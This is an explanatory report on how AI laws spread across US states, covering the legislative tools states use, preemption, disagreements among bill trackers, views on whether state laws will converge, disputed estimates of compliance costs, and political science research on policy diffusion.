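# How AI rules spread across US states, and whether they will converge

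## How states make AI rules, and what convergence means

States write most of the American law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence. Congress has passed narrow statutes, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on sexual images that people share without the subject's consent, but no general law on how companies may build, sell or use AI systems. The states have enacted hundreds of AI laws, covering election deepfakes, chatbots for teenagers, the software that health insurers use and other matters. In *Technology Federalism*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2025) describes the states as "regulators of first resort" for new technologies on which Congress has moved slowly.

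These laws may or may not come to resemble each other. A company that offers one chatbot in fifty states would prefer one set of duties, and legislators who go first usually hope that others will follow. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's choice to adopt a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Diffusion can lead to nearly identical laws, as it has in much of commercial law, or to fifty different versions of the same basic law.

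### Statutes, regulations and guidance

A statute is a law that the legislature passes and the governor signs. It can create new duties, attach penalties to them and give powers to an agency, and courts enforce it against anyone it covers. It is also usually the slowest route, because most legislatures sit for only part of the year. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker from MultiState, which follows state bills for clients. New Mexico's even-year session lasts at most 30 days, and *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) explains that legislators there may take up little besides the budget unless the governor sends a special message opening another subject.

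Bills also expire. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 21 do not let bills carry over, so sponsors there had to reintroduce whatever had stalled in 2025. These calendars limit how fast an idea can spread between states. Barring a special session, a Texas legislator who wants to copy a law that California's governor signed in the fall of 2025 must wait until the next session opens on January 12, 2027.

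A regulation is a rule that a state agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then adopts a final text. The regulation has the force of law as long as it stays within the power that the legislature granted, and a company can ask a court to strike down one that goes further. In Colorado, for example, legislators rewrote the state's 2024 AI law in May 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. In August, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*, the attorney general proposed rules on the documents that developers must supply, the notice that consumers get after an adverse decision and their right to human review. Rules like these contain much of what a company has to do, so two states with the same statute can impose different duties if their agencies write different rules.

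Guidance is a document in which an agency tells companies how it interprets existing law. A typical example is a bulletin from a state insurance department. Guidance creates no new duties, and a court can interpret the law differently. But a company has good reason to follow guidance from an agency that licenses it and can inspect and fine it. An official can issue guidance quickly, without waiting for the legislature to meet, and a successor can withdraw it just as easily. In 2025, New Jersey issued guidance on how its existing law applies to AI systems. Goodwin's *Key Trends of 2025 in State Legislation Impacting Consumer Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's review of the year, lists this guidance among the steps that states took without legislating.

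Governors also issue executive orders on AI, which mostly direct the state's own agencies rather than private companies. Maryland's governor, for instance, set up a cabinet group to write an AI action plan for the state's agencies. Kohler describes several such bodies.

### Who writes the common texts

Legislators rarely write bills from scratch. *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, treats one state's bills as a guide to the next state's because legislators so often borrow or mimic them. Some organizations write texts for states to copy. An outside body writes a model law for legislatures to enact, with or without changes. A model bulletin is written for regulators, who can issue it as guidance under existing laws without a legislative vote.

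The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states' insurance regulators set common standards, writes both, and it uses an accreditation program to press states to enact some of its model laws. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint, has drafted uniform acts since 1892, including the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has enacted at least in part. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together mostly conservative state legislators and private companies to write model bills. Advocacy groups, such as child-safety campaigners and civil-liberties organizations, bring drafts and expert witnesses to sponsors who may have very few staff. Companies lobby for texts they can accept. OpenAI went further in 2026, when it dropped its opposition to an Illinois bill on the most powerful AI models and endorsed it as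 part of what it calls "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws add up to a national standard.

A legislature can also model a bill on another state's statute. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, written for the Brookings Institution, found that bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland closely followed Colorado's 2024 law. By June 2025, three of the four had died in committee and the Illinois bill was still pending in one. Because copied bills may not pass, any measure of convergence has to separate introduced bills from enacted laws.

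### Preemption: ceilings, floors and savings clauses

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which is called preemption. Congress can state this explicitly in a statute, or a court can infer it, for instance because nobody could obey both laws at once. Where Congress has not acted, state law generally stands, as it does for most AI rules today. A president cannot preempt state law merely by announcing a policy against it, so the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws relies on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal broadband money.

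Preemption can take different forms. Suppose Congress requires every companion chatbot (a conversational AI system that simulates human interaction or a continuing relationship with the user) to remind people every three hours that they are talking to a machine. If Congress makes this rule a ceiling, states cannot enforce stricter rules, such as a reminder every hour, and a company that sends one every three hours complies everywhere.

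If Congress makes the same rule a floor, states may add to it but not weaken it. Companies must send hourly reminders in a state that requires them, and must follow the three-hour federal rule even in a state that requires only one reminder a day.

A savings clause in a federal statute lists the state laws that the statute leaves in force. Suppose Congress sets a ceiling for all rules on companion chatbots but saves state laws on the safety of children. A state ban on sexual conversations between chatbots and minors would survive, but a requirement for hourly reminders to adults would not. A requirement for hourly reminders to users under 18 might survive, depending on whether a judge saw it as a chatbot rule or a child-safety rule. Lobbyists on both sides therefore care about the wording of a savings clause as much as about the ceiling.

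Congress could also bar state rules without replacing them with a federal rule. The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have come close to doing this.

### How many laws there are

The newest count for 2026 is 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted, which Niparko credits to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own research and support organization. For 2025, MultiState counts 1,208 bills, introduced in all 50 states, and 145 laws. The two organizations count by different rules, so the near doubling of enacted laws in a year is probably not real.

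Comparisons within one tracker are safer, and they give a more mixed picture. Introductions have risen steeply, but enactments have not kept pace. MultiState found fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) had reached 1,561 by March 2026, already more than the NCSL's figure for the year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which draws on the count Brennen directs at New York University, reports 109 new AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. Part of that drop is due to the calendar. Texas and the three other states whose legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd years did not have one, and California, which signs most of its laws in the fall, had yet to act.

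Trackers disagree mainly because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState's broad definition includes study committees, tax and budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, so a state budget line for AI tutoring tools can count as much as a law on AI in hiring. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), a running list with a similar aim from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, leaves out insurance, education, deepfakes, elections and government use.

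Study bodies also complicate the counts. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) identified 31 states with an AI committee, counting both new bodies and existing committees that had taken on the subject. Dawson and colleagues counted 34 states studying AI, of which 24 had created a group for the purpose and 10 had assigned the work to a standing committee. A tracker of enacted laws will include only part of this activity. Totals are higher when a tracker also lists resolutions, which legislators use to state a view or commission a study and which generally don't bind companies. In past years the NCSL has reported adopted resolutions together with enacted laws, which may help explain why its count of 280 is so high.

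Counts also depend on their date. On November 21, 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) showed 136 laws out of 1,136 bills. The firm's full-year total is 145 laws out of 1,208 bills.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, as reported by Niparko | 2026, published in November | AI-related legislation | 1,539 | 280 |
| MultiState | 2026, to March | Anything AI-related, broadly defined | 1,561 | not given |
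| Brennen | 2026, to July 1 | AI laws, leaving out 28 on data centers | not given | 109 |
| Brennen | 2025, full year | AI laws, leaving out 37 on data centers | not given | 159 |
| MultiState | 2025, full year | Anything AI-related, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| Dawson and colleagues | 2025, to June 27 | AI-related measures | 260 | 22 |
| FPF | 2025 session | Bills that could affect private AI development or use | 210 | 20, including bills awaiting signature |

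The last row is the most useful for a company that wants to know its duties. It shows roughly 20 new measures in 2025 rather than 145. But a narrow count of AI bills misses rules that apply to AI systems under laws not labeled as AI laws. At least nineteen states have passed general consumer-privacy laws since 2018, and by Kohler's account most of them regulate automated decisions or profiling.

### Three senses of convergence

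States can converge in three ways, so a count of laws cannot show whether they are growing more alike. They converge on subject when they legislate about the same thing, on text when they enact the same or nearly the same words, and on company practice when their laws lead companies to behave the same way everywhere, even if the laws differ.

Convergence on subject is the easiest to see. In 2026, Republican-led and Democratic-led legislatures passed laws on companion chatbots, though they disagreed about how strictly companies must check a user's age. Finding convergence on text requires comparing the statutes side by side. Convergence on practice does not appear in statutes, so finding it requires looking at what companies sell.

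A single jurisdiction's rules can change practice elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels Effect, after the European Union, whose rules companies often adopt worldwide and other governments often imitate. Kohler points to its American counterpart, the California Effect, in fields from the environment to consumer protection.

The invented chatbot rule shows how rules can converge in one sense but not another. State A requires a reminder every hour. State B requires one every three hours, in different words, and lets users sue. The two states have converged on subject but not on text. A company that prefers to maintain one version of its product sends the reminder hourly in both states, and perhaps in states with no law, so practice has converged too.

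Suppose both states also enact, word for word, a duty to take "reasonable steps" to find out whether a user is a child. State A's attorney general accepts a birth date that the user types in, while State B's publishes guidance that calls for an identity document. The company then runs two different sign-up screens under the same statutory text.

Company practice converges only if one way of doing business satisfies every state and costs less than several. Cars are expensive to build in two versions, which helped California's emission standards spread. Software is often cheap to vary by the user's location, and a reminder timer is especially cheap to vary. A company cannot so easily vary how it trains a model or tests it for dangerous abilities, because the same model serves every state. Practice is therefore more likely to converge under rules on how developers build AI than under rules on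 what appears on a user's screen.

Companies and trade groups use "patchwork" to describe states regulating the same subject with materially different duties. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from an advocacy group for startups, warns that a firm with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, and CCIA (2026) complains that definitions and enforcement standards vary from state to state. Both groups speak for companies that would have to comply, but the problem is real. Convergence on subject can make it worse, because states that leave a subject alone impose no duties that could conflict with those of other states. The cost depends on whether one product can satisfy all the laws. A company can meet twelve different reminder intervals by using the shortest, but it has no similar solution if one state requires it to collect identity documents and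 another forbids it to keep them.

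## Three views of where state AI law is heading

Lobbyists, lawyers and officials who follow state AI law hold three main views of its future. Some expect states to copy each other until their laws amount to a national standard. Others expect the differences to last, though they disagree about whether that is a problem. Still others think only a federal statute can produce a single rule. The camps overlap. OpenAI, for instance, wants states to copy each other and Congress to act as well.

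### States will converge by copying

People who expect convergence usually point to three laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. California and New York enacted theirs in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, duties and enforcement as nearly identical.

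OpenAI bases its "reverse federalism" on these laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wants every state to adopt the same core: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He concedes that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warns that too many of them would bring back the patchwork of differing state laws.

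In March 2025, before OpenAI turned to the states, Lehane was urging Washington to protect AI companies from "overly burdensome state laws", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's president also helps fund a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit, that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, interprets the two efforts as a search for the friendliest lawmakers. On that reading, the company will favor states copying laws only while the copies stay close to a text it likes. But in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on companion chatbots for minors, and admitted that it had previously declined to back some of them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

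Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois takes a similar position because he distrusts Washington. At the bill signing, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Capitol News Illinois). The bill's supporters describe it as part of a state-driven national framework. By the lawmakers' own estimate, California, New York and Illinois hold about 20% of the country's people and 40% of its AI market, so developers can hardly abandon them.

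In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Several law firms already give clients similar advice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) refers to "essentially a national framework".

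*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a different explanation of why the laws look alike. It compares six state bills with a European code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the AI developer Anthropic. All nine texts share four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks.

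The stricter state proposals failed. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has this requirement. Sponsors in California and New York also dropped mandatory outside evaluations before their bills became law. The remaining provisions resemble what the largest companies already do.

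If CSIS is right, states can arrive at similar laws without copying each other much, because the same companies object to the same clauses in every capitol. State laws would then converge only about as far as the industry accepts. But what the industry accepts can change. Illinois made annual outside audits mandatory with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, over the objections of the trade group TechNet.

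Frontier laws are a small sample, since MultiState counts only a handful of such bills each session among the thousands of AI bills it follows. Copying also occurs in other AI bills. The ACLU (2026) and Brown University used computational methods to study 1,804 state and federal bills and found that AI proposals often "borrow and refine language from one another". But that study covers bills, not enacted laws. A law on hiring software also affects far more companies, of more kinds, than a frontier law that covers a few developers.

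### The patchwork will last

UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports preliminary results from an analysis of 1,116 state AI bills from 2020 to 2025. Democratic-controlled states concentrated on funding and economic development, while Republican and split states concentrated on product safety. States were also more likely to enact AI laws when their neighbors had done so. If states copy mainly their neighbors, the result may be several regional blocs rather than one national standard.

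States also differ in industry and regulatory capacity. California is home to most of the leading developers, and its legislators negotiated with them for months over the state's frontier law. A state with no such companies has more reason to legislate on the AI its residents encounter, such as chatbots or a health insurer's software. California also has a specialized privacy agency that spent more than a year drafting rules on automated decisions, which few states could do.

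Many who expect a lasting patchwork regret it. Compliance lawyers see its effects daily, though they also earn fees from it. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) tell clients of the law firm Skadden that the Illinois statute adds to an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine regards the same three laws as a national standard. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a developer can run one safety program for all three states, but its lawyers must still check three statutes, only one of which requires an annual audit.

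The complaint is stronger for companies that use AI than for those that build frontier models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025) predicts uneven burdens and constant monitoring for both. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that must meet California's rules on record-keeping and bias testing, Colorado's on impact assessments and New York City's on independent audits, each of which defines core terms differently. Colorado has since replaced its law, so the example is partly out of date, but the problem of inconsistent definitions remains. Researchers at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, make a similar complaint about chatbot laws. They argue that inconsistent requirements could make compliance harder without making children safer, according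 to StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns*.

Others welcome differences between state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) collects its statements. EPIC called the White House's March 2026 proposal for a federal law "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In EPIC's view, a strong state law protects that state's residents whether or not other states copy it, and a weak national rule would remove that protection.

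Many state officials agree that they should not wait. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored the frontier bill, said at its signing, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Others stress that a state can correct its mistakes. When California's privacy board approved its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* quoted board member Alastair Mactaggart as saying that "nothing is written in stone" and that the board could revisit whatever proved unworkable.

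This is the old argument that states are "laboratories of democracy", which goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. One state tries a policy, the others watch, and a failure harms only that state. CSIS applies the argument to AI, saying that states have tested strict and modest bills and Congress can learn from the results.

So far, though, state experiments have mostly shown which laws can pass, not which ones work. Colorado delayed its 2024 law, the first broad state law on AI, and then replaced it before it took effect, so nobody learned what the original would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. The argument is also awkward for people who want lasting variety, since states that learn from each other's experiments should end up with similar laws. Lehane himself calls states laboratories on youth protection, electricity and AI education,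 but asks them to align on frontier safety.

### Only Congress can produce one rule

No state can bind another. Even if forty states enacted identical laws, a large state could change its law the next year, and companies would again face two sets of duties. Congress can settle the matter with one statute that binds every state. This is the White House's position. David Sacks, as the White House adviser on AI, complained of states going in "fifty different directions", and the administration called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its March 2026 proposal.

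Others who want Congress to act would accept narrower or temporary limits on state law. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, asks Congress to block certain state AI laws temporarily while it writes a national framework. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would limit new state duties on AI developers in three areas and leave most other state law alone. In November 2026 Trahan called for making the federal rule a minimum that states could exceed, which would not give companies a single rule.

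This view can also include the first one, by treating copying among the states as a step toward a federal statute. Dunne reads an earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft as an attempt to turn the three state frontier laws into federal law. OpenAI proposed much the same in a June 2026 blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### What the patchwork costs

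The main argument for a single federal rule is that complying with many state laws is expensive. For each new law, a company must pay someone to read it, document its systems and perhaps build a separate version of its product. A large company can spread that cost over millions of customers, but a startup cannot. Some companies will avoid certain states or use less AI, and the economy will lose the productivity they would have gained. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cite a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. One-third of small businesses said they would scale back their use of AI under rules like those of Colorado and California.

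Most of the published estimates come from groups that oppose strict state laws. The Chamber based its estimate on one for Colorado's 2024 law by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank. CCIA, the technology trade association, published its own in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The main official figure is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), which covers the rules Mactaggart's board approved.

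| Source | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | Colorado's 2024 law would mean about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output in 2030 | Assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, then ran an economic model |
| Crenshaw and Richards, US Chamber of Commerce | The same law nationwide would mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030 | Extended the Institute's approach to the whole country |
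| CCIA | Preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035 | Took a forecast of AI's effect on GDP and counted all the extra tax revenue as a result of preemption, then added $39 billion for cheaper federal contracts |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | The rules would cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years and bring $282 billion in benefits | Estimated compliance costs for the 52,326 businesses covered, and valued mainly the reduction in cybercrime |

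None of the four isolates the cost of having different laws in different states. The Chamber's figure is based on applying Colorado's law everywhere, so the cost would be the same if Congress enacted the same duties. The figure is therefore an argument against strict laws, and it has little bearing on whether fifty different laws cost more than one.

The size of the figure also depends on the 1% that the Institute chose to illustrate the effect of a small burden. Evidence from Europe suggests that even this is high. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, one of which found that production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. Another found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%. But the review supports part of the industry's case, since the costs fell hardest on small firms.

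The Institute's separate estimate for AI developers varies even more. The Institute projected 328 fewer jobs in 2030 when it applied a GDPR study's findings to venture capital, and 30,359 fewer when it applied a larger percentage from the same study to the growth of the whole technology sector. It left out most effects on consumers.

CCIA's method is even weaker. Its economist started with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and credited the entire gain to preemption. That makes sense only if AI would add nothing to GDP while states kept their laws. In another estimate, CCIA puts the total at $269 billion at most. In a third sponsored estimate, the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, says strict rules would cost that state alone $38 billion.

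Fortune attributes a widely repeated figure of 17% extra cost on AI systems to industry estimates. The figure probably comes from Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives 17% as the upper estimate for development costs under the EU's AI Act, a single law covering 27 countries.

The California estimate is the most careful, but it covers much more than AI. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains how economists built an earlier version for the agency. They estimated the hours each task would take and multiplied them by wages and by the number of businesses. They assumed a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. First-year costs came to about $3.4 billion, including $2 billion for cybersecurity audits and $835 million for rules on automated decisions. The agency later narrowed the rules and cut its ten-year projection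 from $10 billion to $4.8 billion.

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks such estimates run too low. He asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and two of them estimated that a risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours. These are guesses, and a federal review that Rinehart cites found that official paperwork estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. His ten-year cost for the automated-decision rules, $18 billion to $28 billion, appears to be about ten times too high, because the yearly figures he quotes add up to between $2 billion and $3 billion.

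Advocates can also apply a sound number too broadly. Crenshaw and Richards apply a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California to the 29.2 million small businesses outside California, using a coffee shop as their example. By the agency's count, the rules cover at most 27,659 small businesses.

Critics also dispute how much of a patchwork there is. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, put specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. Hayden accepts that a narrow federal preemption could be useful but sees a consensus emerging in the state laws. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland (2025) found that 62% of the AI laws signed in 2025 came from states that Donald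 Trump won, which undercuts the claim that a few Democratic states are setting the rules. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, say the industry's complaint is "not grounded in fact".

That goes too far, because a company subject to two conflicting laws is not helped by most states having none, and these counts leave out the laws of 2026. But advocates of preemption have not shown how much a single rule would save. The App Association, which represents small software companies and warns of heavy costs, conceded to S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

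### Four questions that divide the views

1. **How strongly do states copy each other?** Reverse federalism needs copying to spread well beyond three large Democratic-led states. If states copy only their neighbors or political allies, regional or partisan blocs are more likely.

2. **Does a model text work without pressure behind it?** OpenAI can endorse a bill, but it cannot penalize a state that ignores it. The NAIC can threaten a state insurance department's accreditation, so the insurance regulators' record offers a way to separate the effect of a good text from the effect of pressure.

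3. **Are states copying early AI laws or rewriting them?** The three frontier laws share a core. Colorado replaced its own pioneering law, and bills modeled on it died in other states.

4. **Can Washington impose a single rule, and will it?** Congress has the power, but two attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed by the end of 2025. A single rule would also require a ceiling rather than a floor.

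## What research says about how policies spread between states

Modern political science research on how laws spread between states began with Walker (1969), *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*. According to Baumgartner's 2006 essay of the same name, Walker was a young professor supervising student interns in Michigan's capital when he noticed that lawmakers often asked agency officials whether other states had tried a program. Researchers have since tracked the spread of lotteries, smoking rules, welfare benefits and many other policies. Their findings are the best evidence on how strongly states copy each other, but much of the classic work covers subjects that did not split the parties.

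### Why one state follows another

Policy diffusion occurs when one state's choice changes what another does. States can also pass the same law independently. For example, if a recession cuts revenue in two states, both may start a lottery. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) describes four ways diffusion can happen: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion.

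Learning means that lawmakers look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have worked. Shipan and Volden cite a study of gaming compacts, the agreements many states have signed to let Native American tribes run casinos. Other states' experience helped to explain a state's first compact but not its later ones, because by then the state could rely on its own experience. If a policy spreads through learning, states should keep adopting it for years after the first one does, because results take time to arrive. Distant states should learn about as easily as neighbors, and later versions should change the parts of the original that went wrong.

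Competition arises when a policy moves money or people across a state line. After one state starts a lottery, people living across the border drive over to buy tickets, which gives their own state a reason to start one. Competition can also hold a policy back, as when a state keeps welfare benefits low because it fears attracting poor people from its neighbors. In both cases the effect should be strongest near borders and last as long as the states' policies differ. This pressure is probably weak for most AI laws, since a company cannot escape its duties to Colorado residents by moving to Wyoming. It may matter more where states compete for data centers or developers' offices.

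Imitation means copying a government because of who it is, with little attention to what the policy does. It should happen soon after a prominent state acts and then fade. It may produce laws with identical wording, but such wording is weak evidence of imitation. Walker mentions a 1930s Arkansas law on retail prices that seventeen other states copied, verbatim or with minor changes. Arkansas had taken the text from a model by the National Association of Retail Druggists, so the copying may reflect the druggists' influence more than Arkansas's prestige.

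Coercion occurs when a body with power over a state pushes it to adopt a policy. The federal government got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. Coerced adoptions should cluster just before a deadline and include states that have little in common. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' accreditation deadlines for insurance laws work similarly. Coercion can also stop a policy from spreading, as when Congress preempts state law or a state forbids its cities to legislate.

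In practice these mechanisms overlap. When a neighboring state restricts smoking in restaurants, lawmakers can study the results, worry about losing diners and admire the neighbor during the same legislative session.

### Ranking the states

Walker wanted to know whether some states are generally quicker than others to adopt new policies. He gathered the dates on which the 48 contiguous states had adopted 88 policies, in fields such as welfare, health, highways and civil rights. For each policy he gave the first state a score of 1 and the last a score of 0, with the others in between according to the year they acted:

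score = (year of last adoption − year the state adopted) ÷ (year of last adoption − year of first adoption)

If the first state adopts a law in 2020 and the last in 2030, a state that adopts it in 2023 scores 0.7. Walker then averaged each state's scores across all the policies. Early studies of this kind, including Walker's, found that states adopting policies sooner tended to be larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan.

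Virginia Gray, another political scientist, objected in 1973 that a single average hides differences between policies. She examined 12 policies and found that the order in which states adopted them varied widely. So California's early lead on privacy does not guarantee that other states will follow it on AI chatbots.

Boehmke and Skinner (2012) point out in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* that the score also works badly for policies that more states may still adopt. A state that has never adopted a policy gets the same zero as the last state that did. A state's score also changes when other states adopt the policy later. If the latest adoption so far came in 2024, a state that acted in 2023 scores only 0.25, but its score rises to 0.7 if another state adopts the law in 2030. These problems affect almost every AI law, because more states may still adopt similar ones.

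Boehmke and Skinner replace the score with an adoption rate and add 101 policies to Walker's list. For each state, they count the policies it lacks that at least one other state has adopted, then calculate the share it adopts in a year. A state that lacks 20 such policies and adopts two that year has a rate of 10%. Researchers can calculate this rate without waiting for the last state to act.

### The yearly chance of adoption

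Boehmke and Skinner took the idea of a yearly rate from event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, brought it to the study of state policy. It works in four steps:

1. Start in the year when the first state adopts the policy, and list the states that could still adopt it. Statisticians call these states the risk set.
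2. Make one record for each of these states in each year, called a state-year. Mark it 1 if the state adopts the policy that year and 0 if it does not. After a state adopts, remove it from the list.
3. Add to each record the state's traits in that year, such as its income or whether it is holding an election, and the number of its neighbors that already have the policy.
4. Estimate how each trait changes the chance that a state adopts the policy in a given year, holding the others constant. This chance is the hazard rate, written *h*.

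The last step lets researchers test internal causes and outside influence together. If neighboring states adopt lotteries at about the same time only because they have similar incomes, the apparent effect of neighbors should shrink once the model includes income.

Berry and Berry applied the method to state lotteries from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first, to 1986. Only 3% of the 901 state-years they studied ended in an adoption. States were more likely to start a lottery in an election year or if their residents had higher incomes, and less likely if many residents were religious fundamentalists. The estimated effect of a state's finances was in the expected direction but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

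Neighbors mattered too, but mostly when a state already had its own reasons to act. In an election year, an otherwise average state with poor finances had an estimated 2.1% chance of starting a lottery if no neighbor had one, 6.3% if two did and 15.2% if four did. In the year after an election, a state with average finances and four neighbors with lotteries had an estimated chance of only 2.2%.

A yearly rate can be turned into a forecast. If each state that lacks a law has the same chance *h* of passing it every year, the share still without it after *t* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The expected share that has adopted is therefore

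1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

Suppose 40 states lack a law and *h* is 10%. On average, 4 states adopt it in the first year, 3.6 of the remaining 36 in the second, and 3.2 of the remaining 32.4 in the third, for a total of just under 11. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 − 0.9^3 is 27.1%, and 27.1% of 40 is 10.8. Multiplying 10% by three years would give 12 states, which is too high because fewer states are left to adopt the law each year.

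The lottery dates that Berry and Berry list offer a way to test the formula:

| Period | State-years at risk | Adoptions | Yearly adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 to 1980 | 716 | 13 | 1.8% |
| 1981 to 1986 | 185 | 14 | 7.6% |
| Whole period | 901 | 27 | 3.0% |

At a constant 3% a year, the formula predicts that 50% of the 48 states would have a lottery after 23 years, fairly close to the actual 56%. But it also predicts 40% by the end of 1980, when only 27% had one. Someone forecasting in 1980 from the rate up to then would have expected fewer than four more lotteries by 1986, but there were 14.

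Policies often spread this way, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant states remain. A rate measured in the first few years can therefore be far too low, or too high if the early adopters were the states most eager to act. The lottery record is a reason to test several rates when forecasting AI laws.

### Separating the four mechanisms

Neighbors could influence adoption through learning, competition or imitation. Berry and Berry did not try to separate these mechanisms, but Shipan and Volden did, using city smoking rules. They followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. They built a separate measure for each mechanism and estimated its effect on the odds of adoption. Odds are the chance that something happens divided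 by the chance that it does not, so for rare events the odds are almost the same as the chance.

| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Effect on a city's odds, each mechanism tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's people living in places that already had the rule | 49% higher for each additional ten percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a typical increase (one standard deviation) |
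| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city had the rule | About three times as high if it did |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law on the subject | 26% lower if it did |
| Coercion | Whether state law preempted local rules | 94% lower if it did |

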